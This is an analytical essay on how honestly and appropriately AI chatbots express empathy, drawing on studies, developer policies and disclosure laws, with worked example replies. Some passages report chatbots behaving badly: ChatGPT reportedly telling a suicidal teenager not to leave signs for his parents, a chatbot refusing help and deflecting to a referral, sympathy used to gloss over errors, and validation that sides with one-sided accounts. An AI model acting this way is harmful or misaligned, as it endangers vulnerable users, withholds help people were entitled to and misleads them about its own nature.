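| **Expectations** | Shrinks as people expect more of machines. *Untested for empathy* | Shrinks if people expect less of strangers than of friends. *Untested* | Depends on whether the effort is a surprise. *Untested* | Small, if people think machines are competent. *Tested: it is small* |
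| **Relationship** | Shrinks if the user grows attached to the machine. *Untested* | Mostly disappears. *Tested: it doesn't* | Shrinks only if the effort comes from someone who matters to the reader. *Untested* | Persists. *Tested: little of it remains* |

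## What a machine can honestly say about feeling and caring

The job-seeker may know that a chatbot wrote "I'm so sorry" and still be misled about whether anyone is sorry. People's ratings of how sincere they find such words can't establish whether the words are honest, which depends partly on exactly what the chatbot says.

### Three sentences

Suppose the chatbot has three possible openings: "I've been through this too", "I'm so sorry" and "That sounds exhausting".

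If a chatbot tells a woman who was turned down for a job "I've been through this too", the sentence is false, because a chatbot has never been turned down for a job. Knowing that a chatbot wrote it may help her recognize that it's false, but doesn't make it true. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* goes further and calls any reply "untruthful" if it makes an AI seem to share an emotional experience, which would include "my heart sank when I read this".

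"I'm so sorry" is harder to judge. Taken literally, it reports a feeling, but people also say it out of convention, as they write "Dear" in a letter to the tax office. A recorded apology for a late train deceives nobody, because passengers know that the recording feels nothing. If the job-seeker reads the chatbot's phrase the same way, she learns only that the chatbot has treated her news as bad. However, passengers don't want sorrow from a recording, whereas someone who confides a bereavement may badly want somebody to be sorry. That person is more likely to take the phrase literally, especially if the reply is fluent and full of details from their story.

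Avoiding every convention would make a chatbot sound odd. Zvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* reprints an anecdote from the writer Patrick McKenzie, who ended a chat with Anthropic's model Claude by saying something like "See you later". Claude answered that it would be there when he returned. McKenzie called the exchange "beautifully inhuman" and suspected that Claude answered this way because of Anthropic's rule against white lies.

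A chatbot that says "That sounds exhausting" makes no claim about its own feelings. The remark may be wrong, but only in the way a stranger's guess may be. This kind of empathy also loses the least value for people when they learn that a machine wrote it, so the honest choice sacrifices little here.

### When the user already knows

Some critics would object to all this warmth, even with an AI label. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* reports the argument that offering people an AI that appears to care may count as deception if it experiences no empathy.

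*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based* (2026) describes two ways of narrowing that charge. The first, which draws on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, is that an illusion needn't be wrong if users knowingly go along with it, for instance as entertainment. The second comes from Marchegiani, who doubts that humanlike chatbots always deceive, since deception may require an intention to mislead, and who sees the main problem as "anthropomorphic false beliefs" and their effect on people's autonomy.

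Marchegiani's version is more useful here because it focuses on what the user ends up believing. Someone can know that she is talking to software and still believe that it will worry about her tonight. If she doesn't ring her sister because of that false belief, it has harmed her, whatever anyone intended. Coeckelbergh's condition is easy to apply to a cinema audience but harder with her, because she may knowingly accept the illusion at first and half believe it by the tenth week.

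### Judging by what it does for the recipient

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) sets aside whether a machine can be empathic and considers when its expressions of empathy help people. The argument rests partly on the fact that people tire of empathising, avoid it with strangers and favour their own group. When the team tried ChatGPT on prompts inspired by classic psychology experiments, it showed none of these tendencies. This was informal testing of an early model, so the result justifies further study but doesn't establish how chatbots behave in general. The team also points out that people become absorbed in television characters they know to be invented. Someone may therefore benefit from a chatbot's sympathy without believing that it feels any.

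Inzlicht and colleagues call using empathic AI without telling people "dishonest and manipulative", because users deserve to know that the source of the empathy probably has no real emotions. Given the label effect, a hidden chatbot would probably comfort people somewhat more than an openly labelled one, so a rule that counted only comfort would favour hiding it. By requiring disclosure anyway, they accept that people have a claim to the truth even when it makes them feel worse.

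Their own standard, the recipient's welfare, also gives critics a good reply. Weeks of use matter more to that welfare than one soothing message, and the longer trials give no good evidence that chatbots leave people less lonely. The paper describes several ways machine empathy could go wrong. People may become dissatisfied with their friends' sympathy. They may also leave consoling others to chatbots and get worse at it, as drivers who rely on GPS may get worse at finding their way. A chatbot that validates everything might even encourage someone who is exploiting a partner.

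Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, would object even if the trials went well. They call AI empathy "fake empathy" and argue that using it to placate customers or keep lonely people company turns a human virtue into something technology companies sell. They would rather have AI train people in empathy, for example by playing a patient for a student nurse to practise with. The student's empathy for the simulated patient would still be genuine, just as a $5 note is worth $5 however its owner got it. They admit that selling such training could also turn empathy into a product.

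This objection carries little weight for someone awake at 2 a.m. with nobody to call, but more for a hospital deciding how many nurses to employ.

### Obstacles in principle

The most ambitious argument against machine empathy concerns hospitals. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) concludes that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both".

The argument begins with what a doctor's empathy achieves. A patient may say anxiously that her headache kept coming back, and reveal the rest only if the doctor seems to notice how much it matters. Patients ignore about half of medical recommendations, but those who think their doctor is genuinely worried about them are more likely to trust the doctor and follow the treatment. People also cope better with a cancer diagnosis if they sense that the doctor empathised while delivering it. In each case, the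 patient benefits from noticing that somebody is paying attention to her at that moment.

The paper then argues that a machine can't pay this kind of attention. A doctor's own emotions help her notice what matters to a particular patient, whereas an AI applies general patterns to the patient's data. The AI might identify emotions very accurately, but the paper compares accuracy without shared feeling to psychopathy. If the AI's replies help, they do so only by accident, because it doesn't intend to help. Simulated empathy is also misleading, since it triggers a social response in the patient when nobody is there to share her feelings.

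The claim about accidents is the weakest part. A pulse oximeter, the clip that measures oxygen through a fingertip, has no intentions, but its detection of a falling oxygen level is not an accident, because engineers designed and tested it to do that. A developer could likewise train and test a chatbot to recognise when a patient is hinting at something.

The medical evidence doesn't show that machine empathy is impossible either. Montemayor and colleagues say that the better outcomes require patients to *feel* that someone is empathising with them. Experiments could test whether patients who know they are talking to a machine can feel this and benefit from it. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* adds that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. An AI could plausibly meet that definition, and requiring it to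 feel something sets a stricter standard than health care normally does.

*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) takes the middle position that the requirements depend on the job. An AI care assistant can be useful without making a patient feel truly cared for. But patients in psychotherapy or long-term treatment for chronic illness seem to do better when they feel that somebody cares about them for their own sake. If so, an honest machine would have the most trouble in these jobs, because patients there most want to be told that it cares.

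Montemayor and colleagues accept that a competent patient might use an openly labelled AI as a kind of smart journal that gives feedback on her emotions. They mainly object to calling it empathy. They fear that hospitals short of money will use the word to justify paying for fewer hours of human care, and that patients will learn to expect less. This is their best argument because it doesn't depend on what machines can feel, and it holds even if the AI is honestly labelled.

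### Thin and thick empathy

Under Molly Crockett's distinction between thin and thick empathy, a chatbot's reply is thin however well it reads. Ben Riley, who discusses Crockett's argument in his newsletter *Cognitive Resonance*, writes that people who offer thick empathy to others can "intervene and even take actions on their behalf". His example is Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. Riley writes that Raine thought of leaving evidence of his suicidal thoughts where his parents might find it, and that ChatGPT told him not to. A person who cared about him could have gone to his parents.

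Crockett has also criticised the experiments in which AI beats humans, arguing in the *Guardian* in 2025 that they make people perform "lifeless simulacra of human tasks". Inzlicht and Cameron, in *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, reply that people write to strangers online every day, and that thousands go to Reddit's medical forum to do so. They accuse Crockett of comparing real machines with ideal humans, when real friends and therapists are sometimes tired and only going through the motions. They also point out that critics once expected the telephone to destroy intimacy.

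The telephone is a poor comparison because, as one reader commented beneath their essay, it carries one person's voice to another, while many empathic chatbots take the other person's place. A second reader thought Crockett was wrong to blame the written format, since love letters can be as genuine as speech. This reader thought the problem was that the experiments test how well someone *performs* empathy. If an LLM wrote a more convincing letter of bitter envy than any human, nobody would conclude that it was better at feeling envy.

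The best defence of thin empathy comes from a commenter on Riley's newsletter, who separates "ideal" from "sufficient" empathy. Most people can't offer the ideal kind most of the time, and most troubles don't require it. A job-seeker who wants to complain about a rejection may need only a sensible reply. Riley answers that the people who settle for sufficient empathy may be the most vulnerable, who need much more. Both could be right about different people, so a chatbot shouldn't promise more than it can do. It could say "I can help you work out what to tell your parents" rather than "I'm here for you", which suggests thick empathy.

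Crockett and Inzlicht were still debating the matter in June 2026, in the podcast episode *What's Wrong with AI with Molly Crockett*.

### The placebo comparison

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton compares machine empathy to a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient that can still make patients feel better. He accepts that machine empathy may help people but argues that even clear benefits may not justify adopting it.

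The usual objection to placebos is that they involve deception. A doctor who passes off a sugar pill as medicine takes a decision away from the patient, and if patients find out, they may trust other doctors less. Health professionals seem to care a great deal about consent. *Placebo and nocebo in clinical practice* surveyed professionals in European countries. Of the 237 who answered the questions on ethics, about 79% thought it sometimes or always ethical to use placebo effects with a patient's consent, compared with 34% without it.

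An openly labelled chatbot is more like a placebo that patients are told is a placebo, and these can work. *Open-Label Placebo Is Effective for Chronic Back Pain* (2024) summarises a randomised trial in which patients knew that their injection was a placebo and still had less back pain. Honest labelling would therefore meet the objection about deception without necessarily removing the benefit. But because the trial studied back pain rather than grief, it can't show how much comfort a mourner would still feel knowing that nobody is sorry.

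The placebo comparison also fits some replies better than others. "I'm so sorry" from a chatbot resembles a sugar pill, because any comfort comes from the reader's response to a feeling that may not exist. But a reply that works out why the job-seeker dreads telling her parents is less like a placebo, because it gives her something she can use, whoever wrote it.

Honesty doesn't remove every reason for caution, because even an honest placebo does harm if patients take it instead of a treatment that works better. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that society should put at least as much effort into providing good human empathy, and that people who had it would probably turn to AI less. Whether that counts against a particular chatbot depends on what its users would otherwise have. *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* likewise argues that an ethical assessment of AI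 tools in health care has to compare them with human care, which has its own failures of honesty and attention.

### If nobody knows whether it feels anything

Most of these arguments assume that AI systems feel nothing. This may well be true, but nobody has a test that would prove it. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status".

A chatbot's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any. LLMs learn from the writing of people, who often describe their feelings, so a model could produce "I feel sad for you" whether or not it felt anything. A developer can also train a model to say "I have no feelings", and the model would then say it whether or not it was true. Whether a model feels anything is an open question, so it would be misleading for a chatbot to confidently claim or deny having feelings.

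Despite this uncertainty, some emotional sentences from a model are plainly false or poorly supported. "I've been through this too" is false even if the model has feelings, because it has never looked for a job. The possibility that machines feel something is very weak support for "I'm feeling it right along with you," which means that the model has a particular emotion matching the reader's. The uncertainty matters most when a user sincerely asks whether the chatbot feels anything. An honest answer might be, "I don't know whether I have anything like feelings, and you shouldn't rely on my having them."

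Some critics think that even expressing uncertainty does harm. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* warns that when a developer's founding document describes a model as having wellbeing and psychological security, people's intuitions drift further from what the technology is, and it links this to emotional dependence on companion apps. The worry is reasonable, because users may hear "we don't know" as "probably yes", but developers can't fix this by claiming knowledge that nobody has. O'Driscoll and Dechant (2026) propose that chatbot interfaces carry prominent markers to distinguish "simulation from subjectivity". Such a marker could accurately state that the text comes from an AI, but stating that nothing in the system feels anything would go beyond the evidence.

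### What developers tell their models

Developers have to turn these arguments into instructions. Anthropic put its instructions in the constitution it published in January 2026, which it uses to train Claude. *Claude's new constitution*, a post introducing the document, lists balancing honesty with compassion among the difficult trade-offs the constitution covers.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people set for themselves. Many people would say they love a present they dislike, but "Claude should not even tell white lies of this kind". Claude may keep an opinion to itself, but it should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone it talks to. This clearly forbids Claude from saying "I've been through this too". Whether it forbids "I'm so sorry" is less clear, because the rule on truthfulness covers what Claude "sincerely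 asserts", and a conventional phrase may not assert anything.

"I care about you" is even harder to say honestly. The constitution says that Claude's helpfulness should come from "deep and genuine care" for users. If care means reliably acting for someone's good, Claude could truthfully say that it cares. But a user who hears the phrase will probably think of a feeling, and Askell and Carlsmith are unsure whether Claude has feelings. The phrase can therefore mislead users even when it is honest in the developer's sense.

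Under Claude's constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Claude may give emotional support to someone who depends on it, while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support. The constitution also warns against a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation. A model trained to do that even when it didn't help might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

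Other companies have taken different positions. In 2025 Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote that ChatGPT would probably answer "How are you?" by saying that it was doing well, because constant reminders that it is a language model become tiresome. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to treat the question of whether it was conscious as open, though she admitted that the company's models often just said no. The same year, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that developers should avoid building AI that claims to have feelings or experiences, because people would come to believe it was conscious.

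Jang's approach allows "I'm so sorry" as a courtesy, while Suleyman's would discourage anything that sounds like a report of sorrow. "That sounds exhausting" fits all three companies' positions.

### What the law makes companies disclose

Legislators have mostly required companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, rather than regulating the machine's wording. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must give a clear notice that it isn't. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, at least every three hours during continuing use, remind the user of this and suggest a break.

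New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, whether or not anyone would be misled. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule, due to apply from August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

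Because of the label effect, some users will find the same words less comforting when they see these notices. This is a weak argument against the notices, because any comfort that disappears when people learn the truth depended on their not knowing it. Inzlicht and colleagues call it unethical for a technology to rely on human naivety in this way. The evidence also suggests that the loss of comfort is usually modest.

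A bigger concern is that people may not take in the notice. Many of Festor and colleagues' participants failed the recall check, though fewer did when every page repeated the label. A single line at the start of a long conversation may therefore satisfy a law without informing many users, which is a reason to prefer repeated reminders. But the participants read only a few texts, so the results don't show whether a regular user would still notice the hundredth reminder.

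Even if everyone reads a notice that an app isn't human, the notice doesn't correct a particular false statement the app makes about itself. A companion app could meet its duty to disclose by reminding its user every three hours that it isn't human and, in between, falsely tell her that it lay awake worrying about her.

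## Fitting the kind and amount of empathy to the situation

A chatbot's sympathy can be honest and still be wrong for the moment. "That sounds exhausting" may comfort someone who has just been rejected for a third job, but it would irritate a programmer who wants to know why her code won't build, and it would sound feeble to a man whose father died this morning. Calibration means fitting the kind, amount and wording of emotional expression to the person, the situation and what the system can honestly say. It is easier to examine as a series of smaller decisions:

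| Decision | Information it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person wants comfort, information, a decision or company | The request, a stated preference, or the answer to a question | Treating a complaint as a request for advice |
| What the stakes and setting are | What the person could lose, how soon, and what the service is for | Stock sympathy in a technical task |
| Which component of empathy to express | The facts and feelings the person has mentioned | Siding with a one-sided account in order to soothe |
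| How strongly, and at what length | The size of the problem and reactions to earlier replies | Coldness in grief, or paragraphs of comfort for a small annoyance |
| How to word it honestly | What the system can do and what nobody knows about it | Claiming a shared experience |
| Whether the reply worked | The person's next message | Sending the same kind of reply after an objection |
| Who else could help | Whom the person has, and which services are open | Using a referral to end the conversation |

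### What the person wants

The best evidence on the first decision comes from *SENSE-7*, a set of 695 conversations between LLM chatbots and 109 employees of a large technology company. Over about four weeks, the employees asked for help with whatever they needed and rated the replies themselves. When one employee described the harm a boss was doing, the chatbot went straight to a solution and kept pushing it after the employee wrote back about feelings. Another employee, worried about several projects at once, received seven suggestions, and when they replied that the list was overwhelming, the chatbot apologised but sent three more suggestions.

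*From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reviews the comments on 672 of these conversations. A common complaint was that the chatbot offered solutions before acknowledging how the person felt.

A chatbot that tries to work out from the text what someone feels and wants may often get it wrong. Outside readers agree poorly with writers about the writers' own emotions, and *SENSE-7* reports little more success with a related task. GPT-4o read whole conversations and predicted, on five levels, how empathic each user had found the chatbot. It was right 48.7% of the time. Always guessing the top rating, "very good", would have been right 46.7% of the time, because 314 of the 672 conversations received it. GPT-4o did somewhat better at ranking the conversations, with a correlation of 0.37.

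Newer models might do better, but participants often explained their ratings by citing expectations they had never mentioned in the conversation. Improving a model's ability to interpret text would not give it that missing information.

Alternatively, a chatbot can ask whether the person wants listening or advice, as *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* recommends when this is unclear. But some participants in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* found the chatbot's follow-up questions repetitive, and one resented having to relive a situation already explained to a whole team.

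Some invented numbers show when a question is worth its cost. Suppose a reply that matches what a bereaved man wants is worth 10 points to him and a mismatched one is worth nothing. Asking first costs 2 points but guarantees a match. If the chatbot's guess is right with probability *p*:

guess: 10 × p

ask first: 10 − 2 = 8

Guessing is better than asking only if the chatbot is more than 80% sure. For the programmer, a correct fix with unwanted sympathy might still be worth 7 points, and a question about her feelings might take away 3. Guessing is then worth 7 + 3p, where p is the chance that the guess is right, and asking is worth 7, so the chatbot should never ask. Asking makes the most sense when a wrong guess would hurt the user.

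### The setting and the stakes

Before each conversation, participants in *SENSE-7* rated how much empathy they wanted, from 1 (minimal) to 3 (high). They wanted about 0.7 points more for a personal issue than for an information task, and 0.4 points more for a problem at work than for an information task. Afterwards, they marked empathy as relevant to fewer than half of the chatbots' replies. Shayegani and colleagues report that learning a new skill was among the tasks for which participants wanted the least empathy. This offers some guidance for education, although the participants were working adults, not children.

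Sympathy has even less effect in customer service, where people mostly want their problem solved. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) used the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person helps run a system that participants believe is automatic. Expressions of empathy drew gratitude in only 11.3% of cases and joy in 3.6%. Working hard to lift the customer's mood was barely more effective than a less engaged approach.

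Sympathy can backfire when the chatbot caused the problem. A few people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then responded to their irritation with sympathy. "It glosses over errors," one said. Admitting and fixing the error would have shown more understanding of what annoyed them.

Constant empathy may also be tiresome in coaching. In a pilot for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people tried exercise-coaching chatbots, one of which expressed empathy in every message. A version without empathy got higher median ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction, though the empathetic one was rated easier to use. The sample was small, and preferences varied a good deal. Companion apps are different because people open them for company. De Freitas and colleagues found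 that a warm companion relieved loneliness far more than an impersonal assistant did.

However, the setting gives only a first guess at how much empathy fits. A programmer may mention that she'll lose her job if the release fails tonight, and an AI that went by the setting alone could respond with too little empathy. An AI can also make the opposite mistake and carry sadness into a conversation that has moved on. One interviewee wanted empathy when he asked how to cope with his father's death, but not when he later typed a quick question into the same chat.

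### Does matching the tone to the problem help?

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, varied both the tone of a chatbot's displayed "thinking" and the kind of problem it addressed. Each of the 234 participants told the chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and, separately, about a situation that had stirred up difficult feelings. For five seconds before it answered, the chatbot showed one group a short "thinking" statement promising empathy and validation, and another group one promising expert, evidence-based guidance. A third group saw no statement. The chatbot then gave its advice under the same instructions in all three groups.

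| | Habit: emotional | Habit: expert | Habit: none | Feelings: emotional | Feelings: expert | Feelings: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 45.2 | 34.6 | 30.9 | 53.1 | 43.7 | 39.6 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 66.5 | 72.2 | 63.3 | 64.3 | 71.1 | 60.1 |
| Would use again for this (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.11 | 3.77 | 4.39 | 4.37 | 3.81 |

The emotional statement made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive than the expert statement or no statement did. The expert statement earned more understanding and trust than no statement. Cox and colleagues found no sign on any measure that the best tone depended on the kind of problem. The emotional statement's lead over the expert one was 10.5 points for habits and 9.4 for feelings, but it should have been larger for feelings if people wanted the tone to match the problem. The study also found no reliable difference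 in whether people would use the chatbot again.

Yet participants complained of mismatches. One thought a habit "didn't necessitate deep emotional support". Another, who had seen the expert statement, got useful corrections to a loan application but nothing about their feelings. These complaints can be consistent with the averages, because tone can matter to each person even if the category of problem doesn't predict which tone they want. Some people may want comfort about their snacking, for example, while others want plain advice about a quarrel.

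The experiment is also a weak test of calibration because it varied only the preamble. Some participants felt let down when a brief, generic suggestion followed a promise of sympathy or expertise. Fitting the reply itself to the situation, over several messages, might have had a larger effect.

### What to express, and how much

Expressing understanding is a sensible default because it loses the least value when people know it comes from a machine. The prompts in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) let a model choose from strategies much like the tactics that Gueorguieva and colleagues found. An honest chatbot can use all of them except self-disclosure, which the prompts define as sharing similar experiences or emotions.

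How a chatbot carries out a strategy can matter as much as which strategy it chooses. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes soothing someone from endorsing their interpretation of events. If a man complains that his selfish sister never visits their mother, "Doing all of this alone is exhausting" soothes him, while "Your sister is being selfish" endorses his view of someone the chatbot has never heard from. Models did more of both when people were venting than when they wanted advice. So models already adjust to what people seem to want, partly by endorsing their interpretations more.

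Some users notice. "Lots of validation," wrote one participant in the stress study. "It might have been better if it had challenged me."

Evidence is mixed on whether prompting an AI to be more empathic makes it seem so. In *SENSE-7*, GPT-4 scored 0.35 points higher for empathy, out of 5, when its instructions encouraged it to be empathic. In a small experiment in *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025), an empathetic tone made no reliable difference to how empathic a chatbot or a robot seemed, and both averaged slightly higher without it. Warmer phrasing alone may add little, since the instructions in *SENSE-7* also included questions about the user's perspective and circumstances, which may have changed what GPT-4 focused on as well as how warm it sounded.

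Longer replies weren't reliably rated more or less empathic in *SENSE-7*, where replies averaged about 1,370 characters. But some people noticed when the length of a conversation didn't suit their problem. The stress chatbot led everyone through 11 questions, which took 23 minutes on average. One participant said their trigger "was basic and didn't need to have that many turns", while another wanted more time for the chatbot to get to know them.

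Honest wording needn't make replies longer, because a chatbot can avoid false claims about itself without repeating that it is a machine. Shayegani and colleagues also collected complaints about the overuse of "As an AI, I".

### Reading the reaction and bringing in other people

In *SENSE-7*, participants' overall empathy ratings were 0.66 points lower out of 5 for conversations in which they marked at least one reply as poor, after adjusting for the model, the topic and the participant's characteristics. The poor replies may not explain the whole difference. The same people gave both ratings, and they rated individual replies after the conversation had ended, so a disappointed user may have marked everything down. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer, perhaps because they dealt with harder problems.

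Still, the next message often shows what went wrong, as it did when the employee called the seven suggestions overwhelming. A better second reply would have dropped the suggestions and asked which project was most worrying. Other reactions are harder to read, such as "Thanks, that helps", which may mean that someone feels better or has given up.

Chatbots can also fail people when referring them elsewhere. One participant in *SENSE-7* wrote about the guilt and heartbreak of suing a sister. The chatbot said it was sorry but couldn't provide the help needed, and recommended talking to a mental health professional or a trusted person. "I get the recommendation, but that's not how you lead," the participant commented. The chatbot could have responded to the guilt first, then asked whether anyone else in the family knew about the lawsuit.

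A good referral names something that other people can give and the chatbot can't. *One Question, Four Voices* (2026) compared replies to people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. AI replies scored near the top for politeness and caring language, but other carers drew on their own experience of caregiving. A chatbot that suggests a carers' group can say that its members have been through something similar. Participants with depression in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025) found comfort in a chatbot called Zenny but still stressed how important human support was to them.

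When someone may be in immediate danger, the order changes, and emergency help comes before any question about tone.

### What people tell a chatbot that seems to understand

Fitting a reply to a person requires personal information, and a reply that fits well encourages that person to share more. Almost all of the 21 people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. Some had told a chatbot about grief or trauma. One said a chatbot had worked out reasons for their feelings without being told, which made them more willing to explain what had happened.

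Knowing that the empathy was artificial had mixed effects. One interviewee confided more because a computer program couldn't make him feel embarrassed, while another would have been less open about trauma with a chatbot that seemed robotic. A few assumed that a chatbot built to be empathic would protect their data better, though warm wording is no evidence of that. Most took no precautions, but a few typed instead of talking because they found it too easy to get carried away when speaking.

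These are people's own accounts, and nobody checked them against what the interviewees had typed. But the paper cites experiments in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings, so empathic language plausibly causes some of the extra disclosure.

Reminding people that they are talking to a machine probably won't stop them from sharing private information, because the interviewees already knew they were talking to one. Understanding and useful help led them to open up, so the kind of empathy that suits a chatbot best may also lead people to disclose the most.

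The researchers therefore suggest matching the chatbot's questions to the support someone wants. A person who wants to vent has usually said enough for a sympathetic reply, so the chatbot needn't probe. If it needs a detail to give advice, it can explain why and offer to continue without that detail.

### A scoring rule, as an illustration

Juan, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, propose a formula for whether a chatbot has shown the right amount of empathy:

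appropriateness = 10 − |demand − α × supply|

Demand is how much empathy the user's message calls for, judged by its emotional vocabulary, reasoning and personal detail. Supply is how much the reply contains on the same three measures. Supply is discounted by a factor α, which is below 1 to allow for the label effect. The score is highest when demand equals the discounted supply, so too much empathy lowers the score as much as too little.

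The formula is untested, and it has two awkward consequences. First, if demand is 8 and α is 0.8, the ideal supply is 10, so a chatbot should make up for people's doubts by being more effusive than a friend would be. But in Seitz's experiments, sympathetic phrases made a chatbot seem less authentic. Second, a message that says only "My dad died this morning" would probably get a low demand score, because it has little emotional vocabulary and no elaboration.

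A rule that scores each component separately avoids the first problem. The version below is an illustration with invented numbers:

score = 10 × need × source factor − (intrusion + false comfort + reliance)

A component would score ten points if it came from a trusted person and the recipient needed it completely. Need is scored from 0 to 1. The source factor is 0.9 for understanding and practical help, and 0.7 for shared feeling and stated concern ("I'm so sorry"). The evidence roughly supports that order but not the exact figures. Concern has two rows, practical help and stated concern, because people accept help from a chatbot more readily than they accept its claim to care.

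The costs are in the same points. Intrusion covers unwanted attention, false comfort covers believing something untrue or unfounded, and reliance covers turning to the chatbot in place of people who could help more. For shared feeling after a death, the sum might be:

10 × 0.8 × 0.7 − (1 + 4 + 2) = −1.4

The man needs someone to share his grief, but the chatbot would have to claim a feeling it can't vouch for, at a moment when he might believe it. Here are all the scores, with the three costs added together:

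| | Failed software build | Frightening test result | Recent death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 10 × 0.2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 | 10 × 0.7 × 0.9 − 1 = 5.3 | 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 − 2 = 5.2 |
| Shared feeling | 10 × 0.1 × 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 | 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 − 4 = −1.9 | 10 × 0.8 × 0.7 − 7 = −1.4 |
| Stated concern | 10 × 0.1 × 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.7 − 3 = 0.5 | 10 × 0.9 × 0.7 − 5 = 1.3 |
| Practical help | 10 × 1.0 × 0.9 − 1 = 8.0 | 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 − 3 = 4.2 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.9 − 3 = −1.2 |

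**The failed build.** A programmer on Ubuntu writes that her build has failed for the third time today because the linker can't find libssl. Practical help is nearly everything, and understanding deserves a few words at most:

> "This is the third failure today, so I'll start with the most likely fix. The libssl development package is probably missing. You can install it with `sudo apt install libssl-dev` and then build again. If that doesn't work, I can check the library path if you paste the full error."

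**The frightening result.** On a Friday evening, a woman writes that she is terrified because the clinic has called her back after a screening mammogram. She needs understanding and help, but the help carries a risk of false comfort, because the chatbot hasn't seen the scan:

> "Being called back is frightening, and now you have a whole weekend to wait. Most women called back after a screening mammogram don't have cancer, but I can't tell you whether you're one of them. The clinic can explain what they saw and what the next test is for. Would it help to write down your questions for Monday? If you'd like someone with you at the appointment, you could ask them this weekend."

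**The recent death.** A man writes only that his father died this morning. Advice about funerals would intrude unless he asked for it:

> "I'm so sorry about your dad. If you want to talk about him, or about this morning, you can do that here. Is anyone with you?"

"I'm so sorry" fits the third reply but not the first. In the second, its score is too close to zero to decide by the rule whether it fits. If the need for it were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the score would be −0.2.

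One fixed level of warmth can't produce all three replies. Understanding and stated concern without advice suit the bereaved man, but that mix would score −1.5 for the programmer and leave her build broken. Her mix would give him a list of things to do and score 4.0, compared with 6.5 for the better reply. Warmth also isn't really a single quantity, since the reply about the death has more sympathy than the one about the mammogram but is much shorter and offers less help.

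To use the rule, someone still has to estimate from one sentence what the man needs. The rule also adds the components as if they were independent, although one jarring phrase can spoil a good reply. Its main use is to show where people disagree. Someone who thinks "I'm so sorry" deceives a grieving man might raise the penalty for false comfort by 2 points, and the phrase would then score −0.7 and be left out of the reply.

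### Who should set the tone

Chatbots could adjust their tone automatically or let users choose it. Several people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* wanted more control. One asked for a switch to turn empathy on and off, and another for a way to set its level and list painful subjects the chatbot should avoid. The researchers propose a slider, a choice of empathy components, and an on-screen "empathy label" that shows the current setting and what happens to the user's data. ChatGPT already lets people choose a personality or tone.

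The case for user controls is strongest where tastes differ in ways a chatbot can't detect. In *SENSE-7*, the model, the task, participants' questionnaire answers and whether any reply was poor together explained about 29% of the variation in empathy ratings. Allowing for stable differences between participants raised this to about 50%. So even a long questionnaire didn't capture much of why some people gave higher ratings than others.

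But a setting chosen in advance is clumsy. The man who asked about grief and then wanted a quick fact would have had to change it between the two, and he hadn't even wanted to open a new chat. People may also choose a setting that is bad for them. One interviewee wanted validation when venting but doubted it would be good for a chatbot to take her side against her husband, which it might do at full warmth.

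Systems that adjust their empathy automatically can follow a change of subject, but they can also fail to adjust. Shayegani and colleagues trained small models to show the kind of empathy people wanted in each of four groups of tasks. They estimate that this closed about 73% of the average gap between the empathy people wanted and the empathy they experienced. The estimate comes from a scoring model whose predictions correlated at only 0.43 with people's real ratings, and no users have tried the trained models.

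In one of their examples, a conversation about a cancer diagnosis, the user asks how a type of immunotherapy drug works. The specially trained model explains and adds, "You're doing an amazing job by educating yourself". The researchers count this as a success because the model stayed empathetic late in the conversation. But a patient who has just asked a technical question might prefer to be treated as someone who can handle the answer.

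The two approaches can work together. Users could set limits, such as no condolences at work or no mention of a miscarriage, and the chatbot could adjust within them and ask when it is unsure. Whatever level of warmth users choose, the chatbot shouldn't claim that its heart sank, and it should still respond to someone who says he wants to die.

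## Training and testing a model for well-judged empathy

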